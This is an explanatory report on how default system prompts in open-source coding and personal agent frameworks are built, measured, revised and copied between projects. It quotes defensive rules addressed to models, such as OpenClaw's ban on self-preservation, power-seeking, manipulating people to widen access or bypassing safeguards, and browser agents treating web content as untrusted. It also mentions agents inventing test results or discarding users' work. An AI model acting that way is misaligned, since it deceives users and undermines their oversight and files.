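# How much default system prompts in open-source agent frameworks shape deployed behavior

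## What is a default system prompt?

A default system prompt is the set of standing instructions that an AI agent's software sends to a language model unless someone changes them. The software's maintainers write it, and the model receives it before anything the user types. It typically includes rules about when to ask permission, how to edit files, how to word replies and how to handle commands that are hard to undo. It generally does not appear on the user's screen, but in an open-source project anyone can read it in the source code and replace it.

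Codex (made by OpenAI), Gemini CLI (Google), Qwen Code (Alibaba), OpenCode (Anomaly) and OpenHands are open-source coding agents. A user describes a change to a program, and the agent reads the code, edits it and runs the tests. OpenClaw, also open source, is a personal agent with access to its owner's messages, files and calendar. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is closed source, but Anthropic documents its defaults, and how to override them, in enough detail to make it a useful comparison.

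### Agents, harnesses and frameworks

A language model on its own only produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a test. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until it finishes a task. This requires a second program, called the harness, to assemble each request, run the tools and keep the history. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven harnesses, gives the equation agent = model + harness.

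The smallest of the eleven harnesses, mini-SWE-agent, is about 100 lines of Python. It consists of a loop, one prompt template, one tool (a command line), a list of messages, and limits on cost and steps. Its published scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, are in the same range as those of harnesses a thousand times larger, although the scores come from different models. The larger harnesses mostly add permission checks, error recovery, cost control and ways to extend the agent.

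"Framework" is a looser word. Barbaste and colleagues use it only for libraries that a developer imports to build an agent, such as LangChain or AutoGen, and they use "harness" for a running program that the developer works inside. They also find that the distinction is becoming less clear, since harness makers now offer their programs as importable libraries and library vendors ship harnesses. In this report, "framework" means any open-source project that people install or build on to run an agent, and "harness" means the part of it that sends requests to the model and runs the tools.

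### One turn of the loop

Anthropic's developer documentation gives an example in which a user asks for the failing tests in auth.ts to be fixed. The harness sends the request to the model together with the system prompt and the tool definitions. The model replies with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its arguments, in this case the command that runs the tests. The harness runs the command and sends back the output, which lists three failures. On the second pass, the model requests the contents of two files. On the third, it edits one of them and reruns the tests, and all three pass. On the fourth, it replies in plain text with no tool call, which ends the loop.

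Each of those four passes is a turn, which consists of one request, one reply, and the execution of any tools requested in the reply. Bolin (2026) uses the term more broadly in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, counting everything from the user's message to the final answer as one turn. The rest of this report uses the narrower sense.

The default instructions are sent with every request. In Codex, Bolin explains, each request also includes the tools and the whole history so far, with the newest tool result at the end. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the server can reuse earlier computation. The default text therefore stays at the front for the whole session, while the history after it grows until the harness replaces older history with a shorter version to save space (compaction).

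### The parts of a request

A request is a structured document, and the main providers' formats differ more in their field names than in their design. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Paixão, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) compared four of these formats and found text in the same three kinds of places in each.

Three of the four formats have a top-level instruction field, and people usually call its content the "system prompt". In OpenAI's example, the field contains "Talk like a pirate" and the input is a question about semicolons in JavaScript. The fourth format, OpenAI's older Chat Completions, has no such field, so instructions go into messages.

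The messages sent to a model form an ordered list, and each has a role. System and developer messages are meant to contain instructions from the application, user messages what the person typed, and assistant messages the model's earlier replies. In practice, harnesses use the roles more loosely.

Tool definitions go in a separate list, and each gives the tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema for its arguments. The example in Anthropic's *Define tools* is a weather tool with a one-sentence description, a required location and an optional unit, Celsius or Fahrenheit. Descriptions of production tools can run to many pages.

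Bolin's account of Codex makes it possible to go through a first request and mark who supplies what.

| Part of the request | What Codex puts there | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction field | Working instructions for the chosen model | The maintainers, unless the user's configuration names another file |
| Tool definitions | A shell, a planning tool, web search, and tools from any outside servers the user connects | The maintainers and OpenAI's API; for outside servers, whoever built them |
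| Developer message | Sandbox limits and rules on when to ask permission | The maintainers |
| Developer message (optional) | Extra instructions from the configuration file | The user |
| User-role message (optional) | Rules gathered from several places, among them project instruction files such as AGENTS.md | The user or the project |
| User-role message | The working directory and the type of shell | The harness, from the machine it runs on |
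| User-role message | The task | The user |

Only the last row has to come from the user, but two of the rows above it also carry the user role, so the role doesn't reliably show who wrote a message. Paixão and colleagues found that Gemini CLI and Qwen Code sometimes insert an assistant message, "Got it. Thanks for the context!", that the model never produced. Claude Code keeps adding text during a session, such as a note that a file has changed on disk. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* mentions these additions as a likely source when the agent follows a rule the user did not write.

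Paixão and colleagues use the term "instruction stack" for everything the harness adds to the user's own words. The stack consists of the tool definitions and the instruction text, wherever that text appears in the request. The system prompt is one part of it.

The provider then turns the document into the prompt that the model processes. With Codex, OpenAI's server sets the order of the opening items and adds its own system message, which neither the framework nor the user controls. Anthropic's API builds a system prompt from the tool definitions and any system prompt the developer supplied. Rules in tool descriptions and rules in the instruction field both end up as text in the model's input, though they may look different in the source code.

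### The first request of Claude Code 2.1.243

Paixão and colleagues captured the opening requests of many agent releases by pointing each program at a local server instead of the real provider. The request from Claude Code 2.1.243 was 74,078 characters long. The program ran in a fresh container with an empty working directory and received a fixed test message as the user's input.

| Part of the request | Characters | Share |
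|---|---|---|
| 20 tool definitions | 57,346 | 77.4% |
| System prompt | 9,517 | 12.8% |
| Everything else: harness text in messages, settings, punctuation | 7,194 | 9.7% |
| The test user's message | 21 | 0.03% |

One tool, Workflow, accounts for about a quarter of the total. It coordinates several agents at once, and its description alone is 19,290 characters, longer than all the instruction text in the request. The description restricts the tool to cases where the user has explicitly asked for multi-agent work. The harness sent the description even though the test user had not asked for such work.

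The very short test message somewhat inflated the harness's share of the request, but even a 700-character paragraph from the user would have made up less than 1% of it. The test directory was empty, whereas a real project would often add its own instruction file. These measurements also cover only the first request. After an hour of tool calls, the history can easily be longer than the defaults.

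Tool definitions take up a different share of the request in other agents. Among the latest releases in the same study, requests ranged from 29,387 characters for OpenCode to 124,873 for Qwen Code. Tool definitions made up 63.2% of OpenCode's request and 72.3% of Qwen Code's, but only 40.5% of Codex's and 18.9% of Gemini CLI's. In a sample printout in OpenClaw's *Context*, the system prompt is longer than the tool definitions, at 38,412 characters to 31,988, partly because OpenClaw loads several of the user's files into the system prompt.

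Length is also a poor measure of influence, and Paixão and colleagues caution against reading their proportions that way. One sentence forbidding a common action could easily change more behavior than 19,290 characters about a tool that most sessions never use.

### Fixed text, template files and tool descriptions

Where a default is stored determines who can change it and how easily. Some default text is part of the program. OpenClaw, for example, builds its system prompt from fixed sections on every run. The Execution Bias section covers carrying a task through until it is done or blocked, and the Safety section is a short reminder not to seek power or bypass oversight. OpenClaw's *System prompt* describes the safety text as advisory and points operators who want hard enforcement to tool policies, approval steps and sandboxing. Built-in text stays as the maintainers wrote it until someone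 changes it. Anyone can edit the open-source code, and in Codex a single configuration setting replaces the built-in instructions with another file.

Other defaults come as template files that the maintainers expect people to edit. OpenClaw's SOUL.md, for example, is a persona file, which sets the agent's character and values. The *SOUL.md template* opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Much of the rest concerns tone, but it also includes rules such as checking before taking public actions that nobody requested and keeping private material out of shared spaces. The agent may rewrite the file ("This file is yours to evolve") but must tell the user when it does. OpenClaw puts the file's contents into the system prompt alongside the fixed sections. A template counts as a default only while its original wording survives, and an edited SOUL.md may keep nearly all of the maintainers'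 text or none of it.

Default rules inside tool descriptions are the easiest to overlook. Claude Code's instructions for making commits and pull requests are in the description of its Bash tool, which runs shell commands. According to Anthropic's *Modifying system prompts*, these instructions reach the model even when a developer has replaced the entire system prompt, and removing them takes a separate setting. A developer who misses that setting can unknowingly send contradictory instructions about the same commit. Someone testing an agent "without its default prompt" can also leave default rules in place by mistake. Emptying the instruction field of the captured Claude Code request would still have left 57,346 characters of tool definitions.

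### Effect and persistence

Two quantities help in comparing experiments that differ in their agents and tasks. Take a behavior, say deleting files without asking, and a default rule against it. Let b0 be the rate of the behavior without the rule, b1 the rate with the rule in a fresh session, and b2 the rate after some change, such as a long run or a user's edits to the prompt. Then:

effect = b0 − b1

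persistence = (b0 − b2) / (b0 − b1)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent deletes files without asking in 40% of runs when it has no rule against it, in 10% with the rule in a fresh session, and in 25% with the rule after a long run. The rule's effect is 30 percentage points in the fresh session and 15 after the long run, so its persistence is 15/30, or one half. This measure was created for this report.

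A persistence of 1 means that the rule kept its full effect after the change, and 0 means that it no longer has any effect. Values can fall outside that range. A negative value means that a behavior the rule discourages has become more common than it was without the rule. For a rule that encourages a behavior, the effect is negative, but the two minus signs cancel in the persistence, so its value has the same meaning.

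The persistence ratio is unreliable when the effect is small. If b0 is 12% and b1 is 10%, an error of one percentage point in b2 changes the ratio by 0.5, and if b0 and b1 are equal, the ratio is undefined. Small effects will be common where training has already taught the model to behave as the rule requires, because b0 is then low.

The formula also assumes that the change doesn't affect the no-rule rate, but long runs might make agents careless whatever their prompts contain. If the no-rule rate in the invented example had risen from 40% to 55% over the same long run, the rule would still be lowering the deletion rate by 30 percentage points, and a persistence of one half would understate how much of its effect remained. Experimenters can guard against this by running the no-rule agent through the same change and using the resulting rate in place of b0 in the numerator.

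## What do default prompts tell agents to do and value?

Most of the text in a default prompt explains how to do the job, such as which tool to use for an edit, how to format a reply, and when a task counts as finished. Rules about harm take up much less space. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) measured the proportions across 407 system prompts from 62 vendors.

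### What 407 system prompts contain

The corpus combines 407 files from four volunteer-maintained online collections, gathered in June and July 2026. Some documents appear more than once, so about 370 are distinct. Only 31 files are official publications, all from Anthropic. People extracted the other 376 from running products or pieced them together. The corpus covers much more than open-source agent frameworks, with 155 files from chat assistants and 108 from coding agents.

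A simple program split each prompt into blocks about the size of a paragraph and put each block into the category whose typical words it matched best. A block that mixes tool instructions with a safety rule therefore counts entirely as one or the other.

| Category | Share of classified words |
|---|---|
| Tools and protocol | 58.0% |
| Formatting and style | 12.4% |
| Memory and context | 7.4% |
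| Safety policy | 5.4% |
| Identity and persona | 2.9% |
| Legal and intellectual property | 2.1% |
| Injection boundaries (which text the model should not obey) | 0.2% |
| Other | 11.7% |

In a check of 48 blocks, six per category, the program matched the answer key on 35 (73%), including four of the six tool blocks and four of the six safety blocks. The answer key came from automated keyword scoring, not human readers. This method is noisy, but the main result would hold even if a third of the tool text belonged under safety policy, because tool text would still be the larger category.

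For coding agents and autonomous agents, the tool share is above 80%. The share in a full request is probably higher, because this figure excludes bare tool schemas and the tool documentation bundled with Claude Code.

They also counted 4,725 lines with emphatic wording such as NEVER, CRITICAL or MUST NOT. Of these, 639 concern tool protocol, 478 concern file editing and code safety, and 468 concern formatting. Only 56 concern harmful content, so the lines about tool protocol outnumber them 11.4 to 1.

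Leaked text is weak evidence about any single product. A leak may be partial, altered or out of date, and it doesn't show how the model behaves. For five Claude models, the corpus has both a leaked prompt and the official one Anthropic published, so the two can be compared. On average, 76% of the five-word sequences in the official prompt also appear in the leaked one, but for Sonnet 4.6 only 38% do.

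The leaked versions are also 6.6 times as long on average. Safety policy makes up 34.5% of the official text and 8.9% of the leaked text, while the share about tools rises from 17.1% to 57.2%. The leaked prompts still contain more safety text, roughly 1,800 words compared with 1,100 in the official ones, estimated by multiplying the average lengths by the average shares. The safety share falls because the leaked files add about 17,000 words, mostly about tools.

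Open-source projects avoid the problem of provenance, since the maintainers' own text is in the repository.

### OpenClaw's safety rules and persona

OpenClaw's fixed Safety section dates from the revision of 31 January 2026 and is three lines long. The first line tells the agent that it has "no independent goals" and rules out self-preservation, replication, acquiring resources, seeking power, and long-term plans that go beyond the user's request.

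The second line ranks safety and human oversight above finishing the task. If instructions conflict, the agent should pause and ask. It should comply with requests to stop, pause or audit it, and never bypass safeguards.

The third line forbids the agent from manipulating or persuading anyone to expand its access or disable a safeguard. It also forbids the agent from copying itself or changing system prompts, safety rules or tool policies "unless explicitly requested".

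A note in OpenClaw's Safety section credits Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have. In describing the constitution, Anthropic calls it crucial to remain able to oversee its models and, if necessary, stop them from acting. Anthropic can train Claude toward that aim, but OpenClaw runs on models from several companies and doesn't train them, so it can only put the request in the prompt. The code change that introduced the Safety section included automated tests, but these check only that the wording appears in the assembled prompt, not whether an agent follows it.

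The default SOUL.md tells the agent to skip phrases like "Great question!", to have opinions and disagree, and to look for an answer before asking for one. It also calls the agent a guest in someone's life and tells it to treat its access with respect. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* recommends using the file for tone, humor, bluntness and boundaries, and warns against filling it with security policy.

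OpenClaw's maintainers have reworded the lines in its template that govern what the agent does. The table compares a July 2026 copy of the template with the current one.

| Subject | July 2026 | Current |
|---|---|---|
| Public actions | "When in doubt, ask before acting externally." | "Check before public or outbound actions nobody asked for." |
| Private information | "Private things stay private. Period." | Don't leak it into shared or public spaces |
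| Group chats | "You're not the user's voice" | Speak as yourself unless the user asks you to post for them |

The current wording gives the agent more freedom. Suppose a user asks it to email a client, and the agent is unsure whether the draft gives away too much. The July text applies because the agent is in doubt about an external action, but the current rule about public actions doesn't, because the user asked for the email. The July template also told agents to be generally careful with external actions and bold with internal ones, such as reading and organizing. The current template replaces that instruction with "Do what you're asked, fully."

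The persona's opinions are in mild tension with the Safety section's rule against independent goals, though an agent can presumably have opinions without having such goals. The rules on self-editing are harder to reconcile. SOUL.md invites the agent to edit the file, but the file is part of the system prompt, which the Safety section says not to change without an explicit request. It is unclear whether a standing invitation in a template counts as an explicit request.

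### When coding agents act and when they ask

Coding agents have a narrower job, but their default prompts also have to settle how much they may do on their own. OpenAI's Codex prompt for GPT-5.5, in a copy from June 2026, tells the agent to assume that the user wants the code changed unless the user asks for a plan, asks a question about the code, is brainstorming, or otherwise makes clear that changes should wait. The agent should "implement the fix" instead of stopping at a proposal, and it should try to solve any problem that blocks it before handing the problem back to the user.

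The default prompt in Zed, an open-source code editor, similarly tells the agent to keep going until the task is completely resolved. The agent should ask only when the project doesn't contain the information it needs or when going ahead without clarification would be risky. These instructions appear on Zed's jokingly titled page *Leaked Prompts*, which prints the project's public source.

Gemini CLI gives its agent different rules for interactive and non-interactive use, both quoted in *Codex CLI vs Claude Code on autonomy* (2026), an essay from the software company nilenso. In interactive mode, the agent must confirm with the user before taking significant actions beyond the clear scope of the request, and if the user asks how to do something, it should explain before doing it. In non-interactive mode, where nobody can reply, it should use its best judgment and avoid asking for more information.

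Claude Code gives the model a dedicated tool for asking the user questions. Its instructions recommend the tool for clarifying ambiguous requests and getting implementation decisions. Overall, nilenso reads Codex as optimizing for completing tasks and Claude Code as optimizing for the user's consent.

If a user types only "The login page is slow," Codex's default favors finding the cause and editing the code, because the message is neither a question nor a request for a plan. Under Gemini CLI's interactive rule, the agent has more reason to report the cause first, because the user hasn't clearly asked for an edit. Either response could be right, depending on the user.

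Default prompts change often, and the same program may use different ones for different models. Willison's *System prompt for Gemini CLI* preserves the original version from June 2025, in which the agent's primary goal is to help users "safely and efficiently". In February 2026 a maintainer rewrote the prompt around the stages of research, strategy and execution. *feat(core): overhaul system prompt for rigor, integrity, and intent alignment* (NTaylorMullen, 2026) presents the rewrite as a way to keep the agent closer to what the user intends. The rewrite keeps compatibility with the older approach for models outside the preview program.

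Patsakis and colleagues found 85 prompt files that contain both language encouraging clarifying questions and language discouraging them. The two passages don't necessarily conflict, since they may apply to different situations, but the model has to infer which one applies.

### Risky operations and honest reports

The coding agents' prompts are more alike in how they protect the user's work. Most programmers keep their code in Git, which records successive versions of a project. A single command, `git reset --hard`, discards any changes to tracked files that haven't yet been recorded, or committed. Codex's GPT-5.5 prompt forbids this command and others like it unless the user has clearly asked for the operation, and tells the agent to get approval if the request is ambiguous. Zed's agent must not overwrite, remove or revert changes it didn't make unless the user asks, and must not commit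 changes or create branches on its own initiative.

Codex's newer default prompt lets the agent keep working in more cases when it finds changes it didn't make. Tech Dev Notes' *gpt_5_codex_prompt.md* reproduces an older prompt, which OpenAI still included in an alpha version of Codex 0.148.0. That prompt tells the agent to "STOP IMMEDIATELY" and ask the user how to proceed. The GPT-5.5 prompt tells it to assume that the changes came from the user or from generated output, leave them in place and continue, asking only if they make the task impossible. Both prompts forbid reverting the user's edits, but under the newer one the agent interrupts the user less and guesses more often about what the changes mean.

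Some limits apply whether or not the model follows its prompt. When Zed's sandbox is on, it blocks network access for terminal commands and restricts where they can write. The agent can request wider permissions for a particular command, subject to the user's approval. The default prompt describes these limits so that the agent can work within them, but they would still apply without the description. The rule about reverting the user's changes, however, exists only in the prompt.

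Zed's prompt covers honesty in more detail than Codex's GPT-5.5 prompt. Zed's agent must not claim that a test or build passed unless it ran the check and saw it pass. If a check fails, it should report the command and the error, and if it can't run one, it should explain why. It should also label inferences as inferences and put technical correctness ahead of agreeing with the user. Codex's prompt has a single sentence on incomplete work, which requires the agent to let the user know if it couldn't do something, such as run tests.

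The same Codex prompt devotes far more words to character. It describes Codex as having a "vivid inner life", with tastes, preferences and a point of view, and its stated aim is for users to feel they are meeting "another subjectivity, not a mirror". Patsakis and colleagues labeled every coding-agent prompt in their corpus "operational", rather than cautious or truth-seeking. That label would miss much of the Codex prompt, parts of which are closer to OpenClaw's SOUL.md than to a configuration file.

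### What agent libraries supply

General agent libraries leave most of these decisions to the developer. In their 2025 releases, OpenAI's Agents SDK, Microsoft's Agent Framework and LangChain's standard function for creating an agent treated instructions as optional and added no general working rules if the developer wrote none. LangChain's separate Deep Agents package, which is closer to a complete harness, came with a substantial working prompt.

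CrewAI, a library for teams of agents, supplied a template with blanks for a role, a goal and a backstory. The library joined the developer's entries into a short passage beginning "You are" and added instructions about the format for calling tools. Any guidance about caution or priorities had to come from the developer.

smolagents, from the company Hugging Face, went further. Its code-writing agent received a full default prompt with worked examples and a numbered list of rules. The prompt explained how to alternate between reasoning, writing code and reading the result. Most of the rules concerned valid code, such as passing the right arguments to a tool. The last told the agent not to give up, because its job was to solve the task and not to give directions for solving it. None of the rules explained when to ask a person for permission.

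| What the 2025 releases supplied | Examples |
|---|---|
| No general instructions | OpenAI Agents SDK, Microsoft Agent Framework, LangChain's standard agent |
| A template for the developer to fill in | CrewAI |
| A substantive working prompt | smolagents' code-writing agent, LangChain's Deep Agents |

When an agent has no default instructions, whether it acts or asks depends on the model's training, the tool descriptions and whatever the developer wrote. LangChain's default behavior is therefore mostly that of the chosen model, while Codex's also reflects several pages of OpenAI's instructions.

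### Are operational rules value choices?

Patsakis and colleagues conclude that a leaked prompt is closer to a configuration file than to a statement of values. They are right by word count, but that doesn't show whether the operational text is neutral. Their program sorts text by vocabulary, so it would probably classify Codex's ban on `git reset --hard` under tools, even though the ban is meant to protect somebody's work.

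Rules about when an agent should ask its user trade off the user's time against the risk that the agent will do something the user didn't want. Technical knowledge helps to estimate both but doesn't determine how to weigh them. Gemini CLI can run the same model in two modes, and its rule about asking changes with whether a person is available to answer.

The defaults on testing involve a similar choice. nilenso's *Weird system prompt artefacts* quotes a Codex instruction not to add tests to codebases that have none, and a Gemini CLI instruction to include tests with new features and bug fixes. The Codex instruction suits a user who wants a small change that matches the existing project, while the Gemini CLI instruction suits whoever has to maintain the code later.

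The argument against reading values into such rules is that maintainers add many of them just to stop a model from doing something annoying. Codex's prompt tells the agent not to ask users to save or copy a file, which nilenso explains as a correction for a habit from ChatGPT, where users had to copy the code themselves. OpenHands tells its model that each action is "somewhat expensive", which looks more like cost control than ethics. The GPT-5.5 prompt twice bans talk of goblins, raccoons and pigeons unless they are clearly relevant, which is not evidence that OpenAI has views about these subjects.

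nilenso suggests that Codex's instructions to keep going may also be a fix, compensating for a model that otherwise behaves as if it were in a chat. If so, an agent with those instructions might ask the user questions about as often as a differently trained agent without them, and comparing the two prompts would exaggerate the difference in how the agents behave.

Some evidence suggests that maintainers adjust these rules to the model. nilenso found that the prompt for GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding version of GPT-5.2, was half as long as the GPT-5.2 prompt and no longer had its sections on autonomy and ambition. nilenso infers that OpenAI had trained the behavior into the model, which is plausible, though a missing instruction doesn't prove it. OpenClaw lets plugins for particular model families replace its Execution Bias section, which governs follow-through. Its list of replaceable sections doesn't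 include Safety.

Newer models may also need to be told to keep going. OpenAI's *Prompt guidance* warns that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear, and advises developers to let it make reasonable assumptions on longer tasks. The effect of a "keep going" sentence could therefore depend on the model, since the same wording that makes one reckless might only bring another up to an ordinary level of initiative.

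This is a strong objection to judging an agent's behavior from its prompt alone, but a weaker one to calling the rule a value choice, because a maintainer who decides that a model stops too early must already have some idea of how often it should stop. OpenAI comes close to acknowledging this in its guide to GPT-5.3-Codex, where it describes its standard Codex prompt as tuned for "bias for action" and notes that people may want more clarification in real use.

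One way to separate these rules is to ask whether a well-informed user could reasonably want the opposite. Codex's preference for `rg`, a fast search program, is an engineering choice, since hardly anyone wants slower searches. But many users would rather see a proposal before an edit, and a default that skips the proposal makes that choice for them until they change it. A rule requiring honest reporting is uncontroversial because almost no user wants an agent to invent test results, but unlike the `rg` preference, it concerns what the agent owes the person relying on it.

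Better models may ease the conflict between asking questions and continuing to work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model can ask a question in Codex while continuing with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't respond, it proceeds on sensible assumptions in some cases and waits in others, so someone still has to decide when it should wait. OpenAI presents this as an ability of the model, and nilenso points out that users can't inspect what training has added, whereas they can read Codex's default prompt.

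## How do norms change and spread between projects?

Installing an update can change an agent's default instructions, and coding agents update often. OpenCode's maintainers published 930 stable releases between June 2025 and August 2026, or about two a day. Users seldom learn what changed in the prompt, because the programs generally don't display it. Paixão and colleagues therefore captured the prompts from nearly every stable release of five coding agents, as they had done for Claude Code 2.1.243.

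### How the study captured 1,886 releases

The researchers took the 1,911 stable releases of Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and OpenCode that came out before 25 August 2026 and ran each one once in the same setup as Claude Code 2.1.243. Each run used the typed message "I AM THE USER PROMPT", and the researchers saved the first request to the main model that contained those words. Some releases first ask a helper model for a session title, so the researchers' local server answered those requests with a stock title and waited for the main request. Only 25 releases failed to send a request, mostly OpenCode versions that couldn't set up a model provider under the test settings.

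The researchers then split the instruction text into 349,404 segments of about a sentence each and compared every release with the one before it. They masked values such as the date and the version number, which change even when the rules don't. A language model sorted the segments into categories, and its labels matched the human reference labels on 93.4% of a test sample.

The results apply to default settings, with one main model per agent at a time. For example, Codex ran with GPT-5 in all but its early releases, so the study doesn't cover the GPT-5.5 prompt, which includes passages on character.

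### Small edits and occasional overhauls

Of the 1,867 steps from one release to the next that the researchers could measure, 544 (29%) changed a segment or a tool definition. Most of these changes were small, with a median between 0.6% and 2.0% of the request, depending on the agent. But in each agent, 5 to 10 releases account for half of all the characters edited. Someone who updates OpenCode every week would usually get slightly different instructions and, a few times a year, very different ones.

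Some of the largest changes concern tools. In Claude Code 2.1.69, Anthropic replaced 18 tool definitions with a single tool for finding them when needed, which cut the request from 77,601 characters to 20,380. It restored the definitions a day later. In release 0.21.2, Qwen Code's maintainers instead added 65,282 characters of tool definitions, about twice the length of the agent's instruction text.

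The maintainers rewrote more than the growth in length suggests. Across the five agents, they added 306,176 characters of instruction segments and removed 263,685, for a net gain of 42,491. They added 3,108 segments, removed 2,751 and reworded 537, although the study counts a sentence as removed and replaced if more than half of it changed.

Anthropic's published prompts for its Claude chat models show a similar pattern. Patsakis and colleagues compared 12 dated versions of the prompts for the Sonnet models and found that the average revision added or removed 1,319 words and made the prompt 362 words longer. In a series of leaked Claude prompts from roughly the same period, an average of 15,049 words were added or removed between versions. The difference probably comes more from how completely people extracted each prompt than from what Anthropic changed, so leaks are a poor record of a prompt's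 history.

### Why maintainers change the text

Four of the five agents have public development records, so Paixão and colleagues could look up the reasons for those agents' changes. They used an AI agent to trace each change to the commits behind it, then grouped the commits by pull request, where developers propose and discuss a change before merging it. This produced 496 units, made up of 440 pull requests and 56 commits outside any pull request. In a manual check, 795 of 798 traced links were correct.

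Of the 496 units, 444 (90%) give some reason, but only 236 (48%) explain the change to the instructions themselves. The other 208 explain only the code change that the new text came with, such as a new feature. A unit can have several reasons, and these were among the most common, with safety for comparison:

| Stated reason | Units, out of 444 |
|---|---|
| Model behavior (fixing a misbehavior or steering the model) | 150 |
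| New capability | 127 |
| Maintenance | 102 |
| Safety and security | 13 |

Safety is rarely given as a reason even for changes to the text on permissions and hard-to-reverse operations. Of the 24 units that modified this text and gave a reason, 13 cite model behavior and two cite safety. The text makes up a median of 2% to 6% of the instruction text, depending on the agent. It didn't shrink in any of the five agents between the first and last captured releases, and in Qwen Code it grew by 3,400 characters, to 12.2% of the instruction text.

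These counts probably understate how often maintainers were trying to protect users. One Gemini CLI pull request is titled "Fix issue where Gemini CLI can make changes when simply asked a question". The study classifies it under model behavior, though the fix also protects people's files from edits they didn't request. A maintainer responding to a complaint like that has no particular reason to mention safety.

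The missing explanations matter more when someone later revises the prompt. Suppose a maintainer adds a rule against deleting untracked files because one model kept doing it, and records only that the rule fixes a bad habit. When a new model doesn't tend to delete those files, the rule looks unnecessary, and later maintainers can't tell from the record whether it was meant as a permanent safeguard. Paixão and colleagues suggest linking each revision to the behavior it should produce, the models it applies to and a test that would detect a regression.

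### Credit lines and code comments

Some default rules affect work that other people later read or count. Git allows a commit message to name co-authors, and in 492 of the 493 captured Claude Code releases, the Bash tool's description includes an instruction to add a line crediting Claude. OpenCode had a similar instruction in 312 of its 907 captured releases, until its maintainers removed it in August 2025 with release 0.4.20. None of the captured requests from Codex, Gemini CLI or Qwen Code specifies a credit line.

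Researchers use these lines to find work by agents. AIDev, a dataset of pull requests by coding agents, identifies Claude Code's contributions by the Claude credit line. Trackers of AI products also count public credits. Amplifying's *Muse Code* lists 568 public attributions on GitHub for Meta's terminal coding agent as of 12 October 2026. Such counts depend on how many people use an agent, whether it adds the credit by default, and whether users turn the credit off. After August 2025, a search for OpenCode's credit line would have found fewer commits from up-to-date installations even if usage had stayed the same.

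Anthropic has also changed its rule on code comments five times. The strictest version, written partly in capital letters, forbids the model to add comments unless asked. It appears in 186 captured releases, from 0.2.49 to 1.0.128. Since release 2.1.154, the prompt has told the model to comment as much as the existing code does ("match its comment density").

A team that finds more comments in its agent-written code after these updates might attribute them to a new model, when a changed instruction could explain the difference. The captures show what Anthropic told the model, but not how often it complied. Well-informed users could also disagree about the comment rule, since a beginner may want explanations that an experienced programmer would delete.

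### Copied instructions

Maintainers often start from another project's prompt. To measure this, Paixão and colleagues took each agent's last release of every month and counted the prompt segments that another agent had sent first, word for word. In their collection of leaked and public prompts, Patsakis and colleagues instead measured the share of five-word sequences in one prompt that also appear in another.

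| Agent | Text shared with | Overlap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | Claude Code | 87% of segments | June 2025 |
| OpenCode | Codex | up to 90% of segments | September to December 2025 |
| Qwen Code | Claude Code | 31% of segments | April 2026 |
| RooCode | Cline | 54% of five-word sequences | collected mid-2026 |
| Tencent CodeBuddy | Cline | 50% of five-word sequences | collected mid-2026 |

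OpenCode's early overlap shows that Claude Code's wording reached an open project even though Claude Code's source was closed. OpenCode's instruction to credit the agent in commits dates from the same period, so it may have come from Claude Code too. The later switch to Codex's wording is harder to interpret because Paixão and colleagues ran OpenCode only with GPT-5. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenCode chooses among nine base prompts by model name, with separate ones for Claude, GPT and Gemini models, so a user running it with a Claude model may never have received the Codex text.

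Qwen Code began as a version of Gemini CLI. Its maintainers later added Claude Code's guidance on to-do lists and memory, which accounts for the 31% in the table. RooCode began as a public fork of Cline, another open-source coding agent. A fork is a copy of a project's code that other people develop separately, so a large overlap is unsurprising. The prompt of CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, introduces the agent with the same sentence as Cline's and RooCode's prompts, except for the name. Patsakis and colleagues treat this as evidence of shared source text.

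Copying can spread safety rules along with other prompt text. The prompts for Anthropic's Chrome extension and Perplexity's browser assistant share 40% of their five-word sequences and organize their defenses against hostile web pages in the same way. Both rank instructions by source, treat page content and email as untrusted, and list typical attacks. The texts alone don't show whether one company borrowed from the other or both followed a common convention.

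### Similar features in different words

The five coding agents no longer share most of the wording once copied among them. By August 2026, at least 95% of each agent's segments appeared in none of the other four, and six of the ten pairs had never shared an identical segment of 30 characters or more. In some cases the overlap ended because the source agent's maintainers had revised the original text.

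Meanwhile, the agents' features became more alike. Claude Code could hand work to subagents in the first release captured, and the other four gained the ability between June 2025 and March 2026. All five now send the model a catalog of skills or subagents. A skill is a packaged set of instructions that the agent loads only when a task needs it. Among the open-source agents, Codex and Gemini CLI were the first to add a catalog, in December 2025, and Qwen Code had one by June 2026.

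The likely explanation is that the idea for a feature is easy to copy, but prompt wording has to fit one program's tools and models. Barbaste and colleagues describe several prompts that depend closely on the surrounding software. Aider, an open-source coding agent, has 13 edit formats, each with its own system prompt, examples and reminders. In Pi, another coding agent, each tool adds its own lines to the prompt. Wording copied from a project with different tools would need rewriting almost immediately. Maintainers' stated reasons for their changes show that they also keep revising prompts to correct unwanted behavior in particular models.

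Two prompts can state the same rule in different words, so the 95% of segments that aren't shared may still contain shared norms. Patsakis and colleagues also compared prompts by meaning, using a model that scores texts closer to 1 the more similar their content is. The prompts for the coding agents Devin and Amp scored 0.915 on meaning but 0.014 on literal overlap. The high score may just reflect that both prompts describe a coding agent with a command line, and it can't show whether they have the same rules about when to ask for permission.

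The catalogs also make the first request a less complete record of the defaults, because any guidance inside a skill reaches the model only after the agent loads the skill, and the study doesn't cover that later text. In Claude Code's latest captured release, the catalogs take up 37% of the instruction text. Guidance on how to write and check code takes up 1.1%, compared with a median of 12.0% over all Claude Code releases.

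### From OpenClaw to Meta's Muse

The best-documented case of a default persona moving between products involves Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched on 8 September 2026. *上线12天跑赢ChatGPT，Meta爆款AI自曝老底，灵魂文件来自OpenClaw*, a report by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes how a user, Ansh Nanda, found the connection to OpenClaw. Nanda asked Muse whether it was based on OpenClaw, and Muse said it didn't know. Nanda then had it download OpenClaw's public repository and compare the files with its own.

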